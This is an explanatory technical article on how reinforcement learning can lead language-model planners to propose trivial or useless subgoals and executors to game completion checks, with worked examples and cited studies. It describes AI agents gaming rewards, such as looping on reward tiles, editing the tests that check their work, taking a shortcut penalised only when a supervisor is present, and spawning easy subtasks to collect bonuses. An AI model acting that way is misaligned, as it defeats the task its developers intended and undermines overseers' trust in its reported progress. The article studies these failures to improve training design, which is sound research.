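# Degenerate and Reward-Hacked Subgoals in Trained Language-Model Planners

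## Planners, executors and the rewards they are trained on

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking on web pages, and reading the results. Many developers split long tasks between a planner, which proposes subgoals (intermediate conditions or subtasks), and an executor, which acts to achieve them. Developers can train either or both by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. If the reward depends on completed subgoals, the planner can learn to propose degenerate subgoals, which earn reward without helping to solve the task. The executor can learn to satisfy the test for a subgoal without advancing the task.

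Names for the two roles vary between papers. A planner may be called a decomposer, manager or orchestrator, and an executor may be called an actor, worker, solver, synthesizer or subagent.

### From a bug report to a fix

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) prints a plan that a model wrote for repairing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories. A user reported that Django goes wrong when a query puts two different filters on the same link between database tables. The plan has four stages: reproduce the bug with a small test, locate the cause, implement the fix, then verify it and look for side effects. This division of the work is conventional, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list nearly the same stages in *BOAD*, a method for assembling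 teams of coding agents.

The planner reads the bug report and writes its first subgoal, which is to create a minimal test that triggers the bug. The executor searches the repository, reads a few files, writes a test and runs it. A completion check then decides whether the subgoal has been achieved. In this case, a short script could confirm that the new test fails on the unrepaired code. The planner receives the outcome and sets the next subgoal, which is to find the code that builds the faulty database query. The loop repeats until the planner stops or the agent runs out of steps. The agent then submits a patch, which is run against the benchmark's tests. In Xu and colleagues' formulation, the reward is 1 if the patch passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

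A script cannot easily check whether the executor has found the cause of a bug, so developers often give such questions to another language model. In one of Oota and colleagues' set-ups, a model reads only the bug report and writes three to six yes-or-no criteria, one for each subgoal. A model judge then reads a summary of what the agent did and marks each criterion as met or not met, and is told to count anything unclear as not met. Oota and colleagues use these verdicts to choose between competing attempts, not for training, but the same kind of verdict can serve as a training reward.

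Some systems have no completion check. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent must find a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. To turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into the list 14, 4, the planner might propose the intermediate list 7, −1, 2, −2, −1, and the executor would write the one-step program that produces it (subtract 2 from every number). The system never compares the program's output with the proposed list, although this would be trivial. It keeps whatever the executor's program produces and moves on.

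*JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) uses separate 7-billion-parameter models as planner and executor for tasks on websites. The planner writes the whole list of subgoals at the start, from the instruction and one screenshot. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both roles, and each output contains a field for the subgoal and a field for the action.

An executor also may not follow the plan. Oota and colleagues tell some of their executors to treat a subtask as a hint and to ignore it if the code calls for something else. When they gave a plan to a general-purpose executor on SWE-bench, it carried out all the checkable steps in order in only 12 to 25 percent of runs, depending on the model. This measure is rough, since two human annotators who judged 100 runs from a different benchmark agreed only 71 percent of the time on whether the agent had kept to its plan. Still,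 a solved task is weak evidence that the subgoals were good, because the executor may not have followed them.

### Notation

A few symbols make the later arguments shorter.

- x is the task, here the bug report, and s is the current state: the contents of the repository together with the record of what the agent has done so far.
- πₚ(g | x, s) is the planner policy, the probability that the planner proposes subgoal g in state s.
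- πₑ(a | s, g) is the executor policy, the probability that the executor takes action a when its current subgoal is g.
- c(g) is the result of the completion check, 1 if the check reports subgoal g as achieved and 0 if not.
- R is the final reward, 1 if the agent solves the whole task and 0 if it does not.
- V(s) is the chance that the agent will finally solve the task from state s, given the planner and executor as they currently are.

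Training software can read c(g) and R directly, but it can only estimate V(s), for instance by starting many attempts from the same state and counting the successes. Suppose the agent would repair the Django bug in 30 of 100 attempts from the untouched repository, and in 45 of 100 once a failing test exists. Writing the test then raised V from 0.30 to 0.45. The check would return c(g) = 1 whether or not the test improved the agent's chances.

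### How training changes the two policies

A policy gives every possible output some probability. In one round of reinforcement learning, the training software samples several outputs, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with good rewards become more probable. A reward is good if it is above a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called the output's advantage. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a larger advantage in either direction producing a stronger adjustment.

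Training methods differ in where the baseline comes from. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional model to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which most of the systems below use in some form. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline:

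Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i and Aᵢ is its advantage, which applies equally to every token (word fragment) in that output. If the coding agent makes four attempts at the Django bug and only one succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't affect the update. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

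The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a GRPO advantage measures an output only against other outputs for the same prompt. A poor plan therefore becomes more probable whenever the other plans in its group received lower rewards. Zenkner and colleagues instead use as their baseline the reward of the subgoal that the planner would produce if it always chose the most probable next token. A sampled subgoal becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds this baseline.

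With two roles, the comparison has to separate good planning from good execution. Mondal and Wang do this by sampling K plans for a task and letting the executor attempt each plan M times. A plan's score is the average final reward of its M attempts, which estimates V once the plan is in place. The planner's advantage compares plans with one another, while the executor's advantage compares attempts under the same plan. Suppose the executor succeeds in three of four attempts under plan A and one of four under plan B. Without division by the standard deviation, which Mondal and Wang left out in their experiments, plan A gets an advantage of +0.25 and plan B −0.25. The one success under plan B gives the executor an advantage of +0.75, three times what it gets for each success under plan A, because most attempts under plan B fail. The trained pair solved 37.2 percent of 154 web tasks, against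 24.0 percent for a single 32-billion-parameter model that Mondal and Wang trained on the same tasks.

Imitation training teaches the model to give high probability to reference outputs, such as plans that a stronger model wrote. It requires no attempts or rewards. It usually comes before reinforcement learning, as with the roughly 76,000 example plans in Mondal and Wang's system. It can also continue during reinforcement learning as an imitation loss, a term in the training objective that pulls the planner towards reference subgoals.

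### What earns reward

The most direct way to train a planner is with an executor-success reward, which rises with the executor's success on the proposed subgoals. The simplest version would be c(g) itself. Zenkner and colleagues use a finer measure. They give the subgoal to an executor whose weights are frozen while the planner trains, and reward the planner according to the probability the executor assigns to the correct next piece of the program. Success here means recovering a known reference program, which is a stricter standard than achieving whatever subgoal the planner proposed.

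A final-result reward depends only on the result of the whole task, not on the subgoals. Mondal and Wang train both the planner and the executor on R alone. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, have a frozen executor attempt the task once with the plan and once without it, and they reward the planner only if the plan improved the result. They multiply this reward by (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of steps with the plan, n is the number without it, and α is a constant the developers choose, so a plan that also saves steps gets a larger reward. They add together the rewards from a strong executor and a weak one.

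Developers can also reward delegation itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, describes a planner that creates subagents and assigns them subtasks to run in parallel. The planner's reward is a weighted sum of three terms: one for creating subagents, one for the rate at which they finish their subtasks, and one for the outcome of the whole task. During training, the weights on the first two terms fall to zero, which leaves only the outcome. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) likewise combines a reward for correct answers with one for making several calls in parallel, and adds terms for correct formatting and efficiency.

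Rewards for difficulty come mainly from self-play, where one model writes problems for another to practise on. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the problems are mathematical theorems, and a computer can check every proof. The model that writes them earns reward for problems that the solver can make progress on and that a third model, the Guide, judges to be high quality. Its reward therefore combines difficulty with a judge's score. The parallel with subgoals is loose because the proposals are complete practice problems rather than steps within a single task.

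There are fewer reward options for executors. An executor can receive either the final reward R or a reward for passed checks, which is c(g) or the sum of these values over the run. *PilotRL* (2025) uses a variant of the check in which a large language model scores whether each of the executor's actions fits the current step of the plan.

Often the executor gets no reward because it is frozen. The Kimi team froze its subagents deliberately, because a final answer can be right even if some subagents failed, or wrong even if some succeeded, which makes credit hard to assign. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) describes an alternating scheme that trains first the executor and then the planner, freezing the other each time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works on training teams of language-model agents and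 related topics, found that most of the larger or more practical systems combine several kinds of reward, which developers weight by hand.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea of rewarding a worker for completed subgoals is much older than language models. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a hierarchy of managers that learns to find a goal in a maze. Each manager is responsible for one region of the maze. It can order the manager below it to move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or to search for the goal within the present one. The orders become more local at each lower level, and at the bottom they are single steps.

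Dayan and Hinton's principle of "reward hiding" requires a manager to reward its sub-manager for doing what it ordered, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". The sub-manager gets the reward for reaching its subgoal even if the order was a mistake, and gets nothing if it misses the subgoal, even if its actions happened to achieve what the manager wanted. In the notation above, the executor's reward is c(g) and does not depend on R. This lets the lower levels become competent before the whole system has ever reached the goal. Managers also hide information, so a sub-manager does not know what task its manager is trying to complete.

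In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy learned more slowly at first than an ordinary learner without levels, and then much faster. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either one, and they advise reading the results with care. They also concede that each sub-manager must learn to carry out every order its manager might give, appropriate or not, which is very inefficient for some tasks.

The managers in the maze, however, had only five orders to choose from, and the agent's position on the grid determined whether a sub-manager had obeyed. A language-model planner can write any subgoal that fits into a sentence, and someone has to supply a check for it. A manager in the maze also earned its reward for completing the task set by the level above, not for a sub-manager's success in itself. With an executor-success reward, the planner benefits directly when the executor completes whatever the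 planner asked for.

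## What makes a subgoal degenerate, and when that is specification gaming

An executor can complete a subgoal without bringing the agent any closer to solving the task, so completion and usefulness need separate measures. Let p(g) be the probability that the executor achieves subgoal g from the current state s. Let Δ(g) be the gain, the amount by which the chance of solving the whole task rises once the executor has achieved g:

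Δ(g) = (average of V(s′)) − V(s)

Here s′ ranges over the states the executor may end up in after achieving g. In the Django example, a failing test raised V from 0.30 to 0.45, a gain of 0.15.

A subgoal is degenerate if it earns reward in training and its gain is zero or negative.

- A trivial subgoal takes almost no work. Its p(g) is close to 1, and achieving it hardly changes the state.
- A redundant subgoal asks for something that already holds, or that another subagent already has as its assignment. It may cost real work in the second case, but the agent would have had the result anyway.
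- An irrelevant subgoal may be easy or hard, but the solution doesn't depend on it. Its gain is often slightly negative, because it uses up steps.

The table gives invented but plausible values for the Django bug.

| Subgoal | p(g) | Gain | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | 0.60 | +0.15 | useful |
| Create an empty notes file | 1.00 | 0 | trivial |
| Write the same test again | 1.00 | 0 | redundant |
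| Add type annotations to the email module | 0.90 | −0.02 | irrelevant |
| Obtain the reporter's private database | 0 | +0.30 | impossible |
| Correct a function that does not exist | 0 | none | ungrounded |

If the planner's reward is the executor's success rate, the useful subgoal earns 0.60 and each of the three degenerate ones earns more. The last two rows show different planning errors. The executor cannot achieve an impossible subgoal, and an ungrounded one refers to something absent from the environment. Neither earns reward, so training should make both rarer, unless the completion check gives false passes.

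An easy subgoal with a large gain is ideal, so a high p(g) is not a fault in itself. A planner that hands over the entire task as one subgoal has a different failure, option collapse, in which the division of labour disappears. That subgoal isn't degenerate, because its gain is as large as it can be.

### Hard cases

A subgoal such as "find the function that builds the query" changes nothing in the repository, but it can still have a gain because the state includes the record of what the agent has found out. Suppose that in two-thirds of runs the executor traces the fault to a simple function and V rises from 0.30 to 0.60. In the other third, it traces the fault to a difficult part of the code and V drops to 0.15. The average V after the search is 0.45, so the search was worth making even though it lowered V in a third of the runs.

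Verification is harder to judge because it nearly always passes. Suppose a patch is correct in 95 percent of runs, and a test run lets the agent repair three in five of the faulty ones. Running the tests then raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.98, a small but real gain. But if the subgoal is worded as "confirm that all tests pass", the executor achieves it mostly when the patch was already correct. V is then close to 1, and the formula counts the patch's existing correctness as a gain from the subgoal. It is safer to compare runs in which the planner assigns the subgoal with runs in which it does not. A second test run on an unchanged patch is redundant by either measure.

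A small but necessary step can appear to have no gain. If the patch needs an import line and the executor would always add it, V(s) already accounts for the line, so adding it leaves V unchanged. The line's importance shows only when something prevents the agent from ever adding it, and V falls to zero. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the same problem in language models' written reasoning, where a sentence removed at one point often resurfaces later, and proposes measuring a sentence's effect with its content absent from the whole text. A planner rewarded for each completed subgoal could exploit such a measure by splitting one useful subgoal into ten necessary fragments. Only a comparison of whole plans would reveal that the splitting added nothing.

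### Opaque subgoals that help

A subgoal can also look odd to a human and still be useful. Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) studied this in *SCOPE*, using TextCraft, a text-only simplification of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a target item. They showed a language model 50 example runs and had it write a completion check and a Python function that splits a run into subgoals. They then trained a small planner and executor, with 11 million parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The executor's reward depended on achieving the subgoal and the planner's on crafting the target item.

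Each subgoal is a list of items that the agent should hold. For a birch trapdoor, the generated subgoals were one log, six planks and one trapdoor. In the example run, the hand-made subgoals listed the whole inventory after each crafting step. The agent succeeded in 56 percent of tasks with the generated subgoals, 58 percent with the hand-made ones and 28 percent with none. If those rates come from the 1,000 tasks set aside for testing, the two-point gap between generated and hand-made subgoals could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues call the generated subgoals far less interpretable, but the trapdoor example is quite readable, so the result is better evidence that rough subgoals work than that incomprehensible ones do.

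The match between subgoal and task mattered much more. Lu and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the item names in the generated subgoals with other names, and kept the replacements through training and testing. Final success fell to 9 percent, compared with 28 percent without any subgoals. However, the executor achieved only 29 percent of the altered subgoals, so much of the drop may have come from subgoals it could not achieve rather than from irrelevant ones that it did.

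The trained planner in the experiment also drifted towards easy subgoals, but this drift was harmless. When the executor kept failing at a subgoal, the planner learned to replace it with an easier one, and final success rose as it did so. An executor that followed a fixed list of achievable subgoals solved only 24 percent of tasks.

### Tests that do not rely on appearance

Reading a plan is a poor way to estimate its gains. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the equivalent of Δ for steps in written mathematical reasoning. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in a solution and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, and the two checks seem equally important from the text alone. The model's chance of reaching its correct answer did not change after one check,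 but rose from about 52 to 94 percent after the other, in which it found a sign error.

Capable language-model judges identified the important steps in such solutions better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the highest accuracy possible given the measurement noise. Judges that Du and colleagues trained for this task improved considerably on solutions with wrong answers but remained poor on solutions with correct ones. A judge that scores a plan from its text faces much the same difficulty, although a reasoning step is not a subgoal handed to an executor.

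An alternative is to remove the subgoal and see whether final success drops. Si and colleagues do this for a whole plan by comparing an executor's results with and without it. Removing a single subgoal is less informative, because the executor may have been ignoring it or may do the same thing unprompted. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on one reasoning step often has no measurable effect, so it removes groups of steps instead.

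The agent must also be free to continue after the removal. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains that forcing an immediate answer is misleading when a necessary step always comes late, because every earlier point then yields a wrong answer and all the steps before the necessary one look equally unimportant. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead replaces a step with a corrupted one and lets the model continue. It gives a step a high importance score if corrupting it repeatedly ruins the solution. On ten questions, pruning the dispensable steps raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, so many of the original steps were redundant, at least in that small sample.

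Such comparisons need many runs. With V near 0.5 and 50 attempts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so a gain of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from noise. Du and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that the chance of success stays flat between occasional jumps, which lets them pool neighbouring steps. The choice of task also matters, because an agent that nearly always succeeds cannot gain much from any subgoal. Du and colleagues found fewer influential steps on easy problems.

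#### Random, rule-based and perfect replacements

A planner's choices should at least beat random ones. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that takes a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In small grid mazes, a program listed the available milestones, such as taking a key or opening a door, and a selector picked one. The learning agent earned a bonus of 0.025 the first time it completed the chosen milestone, up to 0.1 per episode. Repeating a milestone earned no bonus, which rules out one kind of redundant subgoal.

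Ma and colleagues compared Jev, a uniformly random selector and a hand-written rule, giving each the same candidates and bonus. After 20,000 steps in two mazes, all three ended at zero success, as did an agent with no subgoals. Jev's semantic knowledge therefore brought no lasting improvement over random selection. But each condition had only one training run, and because all the selectors scored zero, the results don't show which is better. The agent also did not see the chosen milestone, which affected only its reward, though variants that showed it the rule's milestone also ended at zero.

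With a pretrained controller on Atari games, Jev's choices scored higher than random ones on Seaquest (382.7 against 345.3) but lower on Freeway (17.2 against 19.7).

In older runs on the game Montezuma's Revenge, Jev devoted 77 percent of its selections to obtaining a key. This was a sensible choice because the player needs the key, but the agent completed the subgoal only twice in 481,153 selections. The key is the opposite of a degenerate subgoal because its gain is large and its p(g) is almost zero. Across all subgoals, the agent completed 0.36 percent of Jev's choices, compared with 1.98 percent of random ones. Jev received no information about what the agent could currently do, and its weights were frozen, so it could not learn from the failures.

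The opposite test replaces the planner's subgoals with the best ones available. *LogLook* (2026), on planning for simulated robots, does this by giving the same executor subgoals taken directly from the simulator. Over 800 episodes, the executor succeeded only with the planner's subgoals in 59 and only with the simulator's in 62, which left little room for better subgoals to help. Testing both random and perfect subgoals gives a floor and a ceiling for a planner's contribution.

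Neither test helps much if the planner has memorized its training tasks. The last check therefore measures final success on new tasks, with all subgoal rewards switched off. Ma and colleagues evaluate their agents this way in their main experiments, on fixed sets of environments and without Jev's help or bonuses.

### Hackable rewards

Whether training favours a degenerate subgoal depends on the proxy reward, the reward that the training software actually computes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the danger. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

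J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true objective, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true total. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

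The subgoals in the table above show the same reversal. One planner proposes the reproducing test and the other proposes the empty notes file. If a failed attempt at the test leaves V at 0.30, the test, which is the useful subgoal, earns 0.60 on average and raises the probability of a solution to 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.39. The notes file earns 1.00 and leaves the probability at 0.30.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackable proxies are very rare. The argument is simplest for agents that can choose between policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of a run. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and let the agent follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy π scores the same as this mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ =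 β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to ordinary randomized policies, provided the set leaves room to vary every action probability slightly. Language models choose their outputs with such probabilities, which training adjusts gradually. So in practice almost any reward for completed subgoals is hackable, and we learn little about a particular system from the label alone. The definition also includes reversals that training would hardly ever find. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. If designers restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, useful unhackable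 proxies always exist.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader and less formal idea, which it defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, the designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat circled in one place to hit the same blocks repeatedly.

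The boat resembles a planner that collects subgoal rewards without finishing the task. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as designed. They count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming and divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong behaviour. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the environment allows a way around the challenge. A planner that proposes trivial subgoals because it is rewarded when its executor succeeds is an example of the first kind. An executor that edits the test used to check its work is an example of the second.

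Training can reinforce a useless subgoal without any specification gaming. When the reward depends only on the final result, GRPO can make subgoals that contributed nothing to a successful run more probable along with those that helped, even though the planner would have earned the same reward without the useless ones. This happens because of how training assigns credit, not because of a loophole in the reward.

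### Does finite evaluation make hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that no reward design can remove reward hacking entirely. They adapt the result from the economics of employment that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Their main proposition assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training makes the agent respond to the evaluation, and that the agent's resources are limited.

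In their model, the designers give dimension i a true weight wᵢ. The evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it does not cover

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. Relative to the true weights, the uncovered dimensions always come off worst, so the agent puts less effort into them than the designers would want.

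The proposition gives the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on the case. Suppose a planner divides its effort between completing subgoals, which the evaluation covers, and making them useful, which it does not. Let both have true weight 1, let the evaluation give completion a weight of 1, and let the quality of each be the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is even. With λ = 0.5, the planner puts 80 percent of its effort into completion and 20 percent into usefulness, but total quality is only 5 percent below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, usefulness gets 1 percent of the effort and the loss is 23 percent.

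"Hacking" also has a weaker meaning here than in Skalse and colleagues' definition. Wang and Huang prove that the agent falls short of the best possible allocation, but not that further training makes it worse on the true objective. Their proposition would still hold if the agent improved on that objective throughout training.

The premise that evaluation is incomplete holds for most practical tasks. A test suite for the Django bug, for example, may not check readability or some of the code's behaviour. Wang and Huang accept that the premise can fail in formal verification, where a computer checks a result against a complete specification. They also concede that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one, as when writing a reproducing test carefully also leads to a better diagnosis.

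Their answer to one objection is weak. A critic might propose a single overall score for the whole run, and they reply that one number provides only one dimension of feedback. But the designers' true objective in their model is also one number, a weighted sum over all the dimensions, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. The agent's incentives depend on which dimensions influence the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

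A fifth premise is that many pairs of an agent's tools can interact, so the number of things that might go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation then covers a shrinking share of them unless its budget grows as fast. This is plausible for a planner with many subagents, but it again assumes that evaluators must test each interaction separately. A test of the final product can catch many bad interactions at once.

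### Exploitation, local optima and lack of ability

A planner may propose useless subgoals because the reward favours them, because training settled on a mediocre habit, or because the model is not capable enough to propose better ones. The most direct way to tell these apart is to write some good plans by hand and score them with the training reward.

| Cause | Good plans score | Further evidence |
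|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the reward | lower than the learned plans | training reward rises while final success stalls or falls |
| Poor local optimum | higher, but the planner rarely samples them | training on examples of good plans gets it out |
| Lack of ability | higher, but the model cannot produce or execute them | the failure predates training, and a stronger model does better |

Failures caused by limited ability often come from the executor. In LogLook's tests, the robot inserted a peg in only 9 of 50 episodes even with subgoals from the simulator. In a text simulation of household tasks, *Multi²* (2026) attributes only 2 of 54 failed episodes to bad subgoals on familiar tasks, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Oota and colleagues separate the planner's role from the executor's by running every planning style on every task, which shows whether a different choice of plan would have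 worked. Planners can also lack ability early in training, when, according to *HIPIF* (2026), a model struggles to simultaneously propose meaningful subgoals, decide when to switch and carry out the current one. Redundant subgoals at that stage aren't necessarily a sign of exploitation.

#### The gridworlds revisited

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows all three causes in a controlled setting. It converts the small test environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) into text for language models. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. The setup has no planner or executor, but one environment, Boat Race, rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles on the way round a track, much as a subgoal reward is given for intermediate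 steps.

Four models released in 2025 first played without any training on the environments. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B completed laps. The prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards, so some failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still below the 48 that the reasoning version reached without that instruction.

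A good hidden score could also be accidental. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, the reasoning model scored highly because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward with GRPO. Before training, the models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward, without the gap that appeared later. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. The untrained reasoning model had earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps. The loop and the intended behaviour therefore earn almost the same training reward, so training puts little pressure on a model that finds the loop first to abandon it.

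In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the model settled on the shortcut before it discovered the safe path. Poor exploration can explain why the model takes the shortcut under supervision. But without a supervisor the shortcut earns more, so even a model that explored thoroughly would choose it.

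Island Navigation is a clearer case of a local optimum, because its observed reward is also the true reward. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Drowning ends the episode early and avoids further step penalties, so it scored better than wandering. One 14-billion-parameter run found the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same size did not reliably do so.

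Several standard remedies failed. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, and a longer record of past moves did not help. A small bonus for varied outputs did not remove the exploits, and a larger one made the outputs incoherent. Comparing individual actions taken from the same state, instead of whole runs, changed nothing in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. These remedies all change the learner but not the reward, so they could not be expected to help where the reward favours the shortcut. Their failure in Island Navigation is more informative, because the reward there was correct and the models still did not find the behaviour it favoured.

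## Why rewarding a planner for executor success favours easy subgoals

A planner that earns reward whenever its executor succeeds has an incentive to ask for things the executor can already do. The argument has four premises:

- The planner's reward is 1 when c(g) = 1 and 0 otherwise.
- Possible subgoals differ in p(g), the executor's chance of achieving them.
- The planner is able to find easy subgoals.
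- Nothing else in the reward ties the subgoal to the task.

If all four hold, the expected reward for proposing g is p(g), and training moves the planner towards the subgoals with the highest p(g). The reward does not include the gain Δ(g), so training does not favour a useful subgoal over a useless one that is equally easy.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An agent starts work on a bug with V = 0.20, and its planner chooses among three subgoals. A failed attempt leaves V at 0.20.

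| Subgoal | p(g) | V if achieved | Expected final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reproduce the bug | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Write a working patch | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The last-column value for reproducing the bug is 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.375. The patch ranks first by final success and the file listing ranks last. Ranking by executor success reverses the order.

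Even a subgoal that starts out rare can come to dominate in this way. In an idealized form of training, each round multiplies the probability of every subgoal by e^(0.1 × p(g)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of proposing to list files rather than reproduce the bug then grow by about 3 percent per round. If the planner starts out proposing the listing a hundred times less often, the two become equally likely after about 160 rounds.

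Most real rewards also include the final result. Let a be the share of the reward that comes from executor success, with the rest coming from final success. The expected rewards are then

- 0.20 + 0.79a for listing the files
- 0.375 + 0.325a for reproducing the bug
- 0.41 − 0.11a for writing the patch

In this example, the patch earns the planner the most reward when a, the share of executor success in its reward, is below about 0.08. Between about 0.08 and 0.38, reproducing the bug earns the most. A small share is therefore enough to change the planner's best choice, but listing the files, the useless subgoal, earns the most only above about 0.38.

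The threshold is much lower on hard tasks. Suppose V starts at 0.02 and reproducing the bug raises it to 0.045, both a tenth of the earlier values. The difference in final success between the subgoals is now far smaller, but the difference in p(g) is unchanged, so listing the files scores higher than reproducing the bug once a exceeds about 0.06. A mixture that works on easy tasks can therefore favour degenerate subgoals on hard ones, where the agent most needs good subgoals.

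### Adding up the rewards of many subgoals

A planner that earns a reward for each completed subgoal can also increase its total by setting more subgoals. As a single subgoal, the patch earns 0.30 on average. Suppose the planner divides it into ten steps that the executor must complete in order, each with a success rate of 0.887, so that the whole patch still succeeds 30 percent of the time. The executor completes about 5.5 steps on average before it fails or finishes, so the planner earns about 18 times as much for the same work. Ten file listings would earn 9.9, and only the agent's budget limits how many the planner can request.

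Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, observed a language model favouring easy subtasks. Their agent can launch copies of itself on subtasks that it writes, so one model is both planner and executor. Each copy earns a reward for succeeding at its own task, plus a bonus of λ times the fraction of its subtasks that succeed. They compared this bonus with one of λ times the number of successful subtasks, using λ = 0.4 and 50 training steps in an artificial crafting game. When the bonus depended on the number of successes, the model launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40. Training remained stable with the fraction-based bonus.

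This is direct evidence that rewarding executor success can produce trivial subgoals, even when the planner is also rewarded for the task itself. Rewarding the fraction of subtasks that succeed weakens the incentive to choose easy ones but does not remove it. In the invented example, a planner that adds a file listing as a second subgoal, alongside reproducing the bug, raises the average success rate from 0.70 to 0.845. At λ = 0.4, this adds about 0.06 to the reward, and the total bonus can never exceed 0.4. When the bonus is based on the number of successful subtasks instead, every extra listing adds about 0.4. Fifty steps may be too few for the effects of the weaker incentive to appear.

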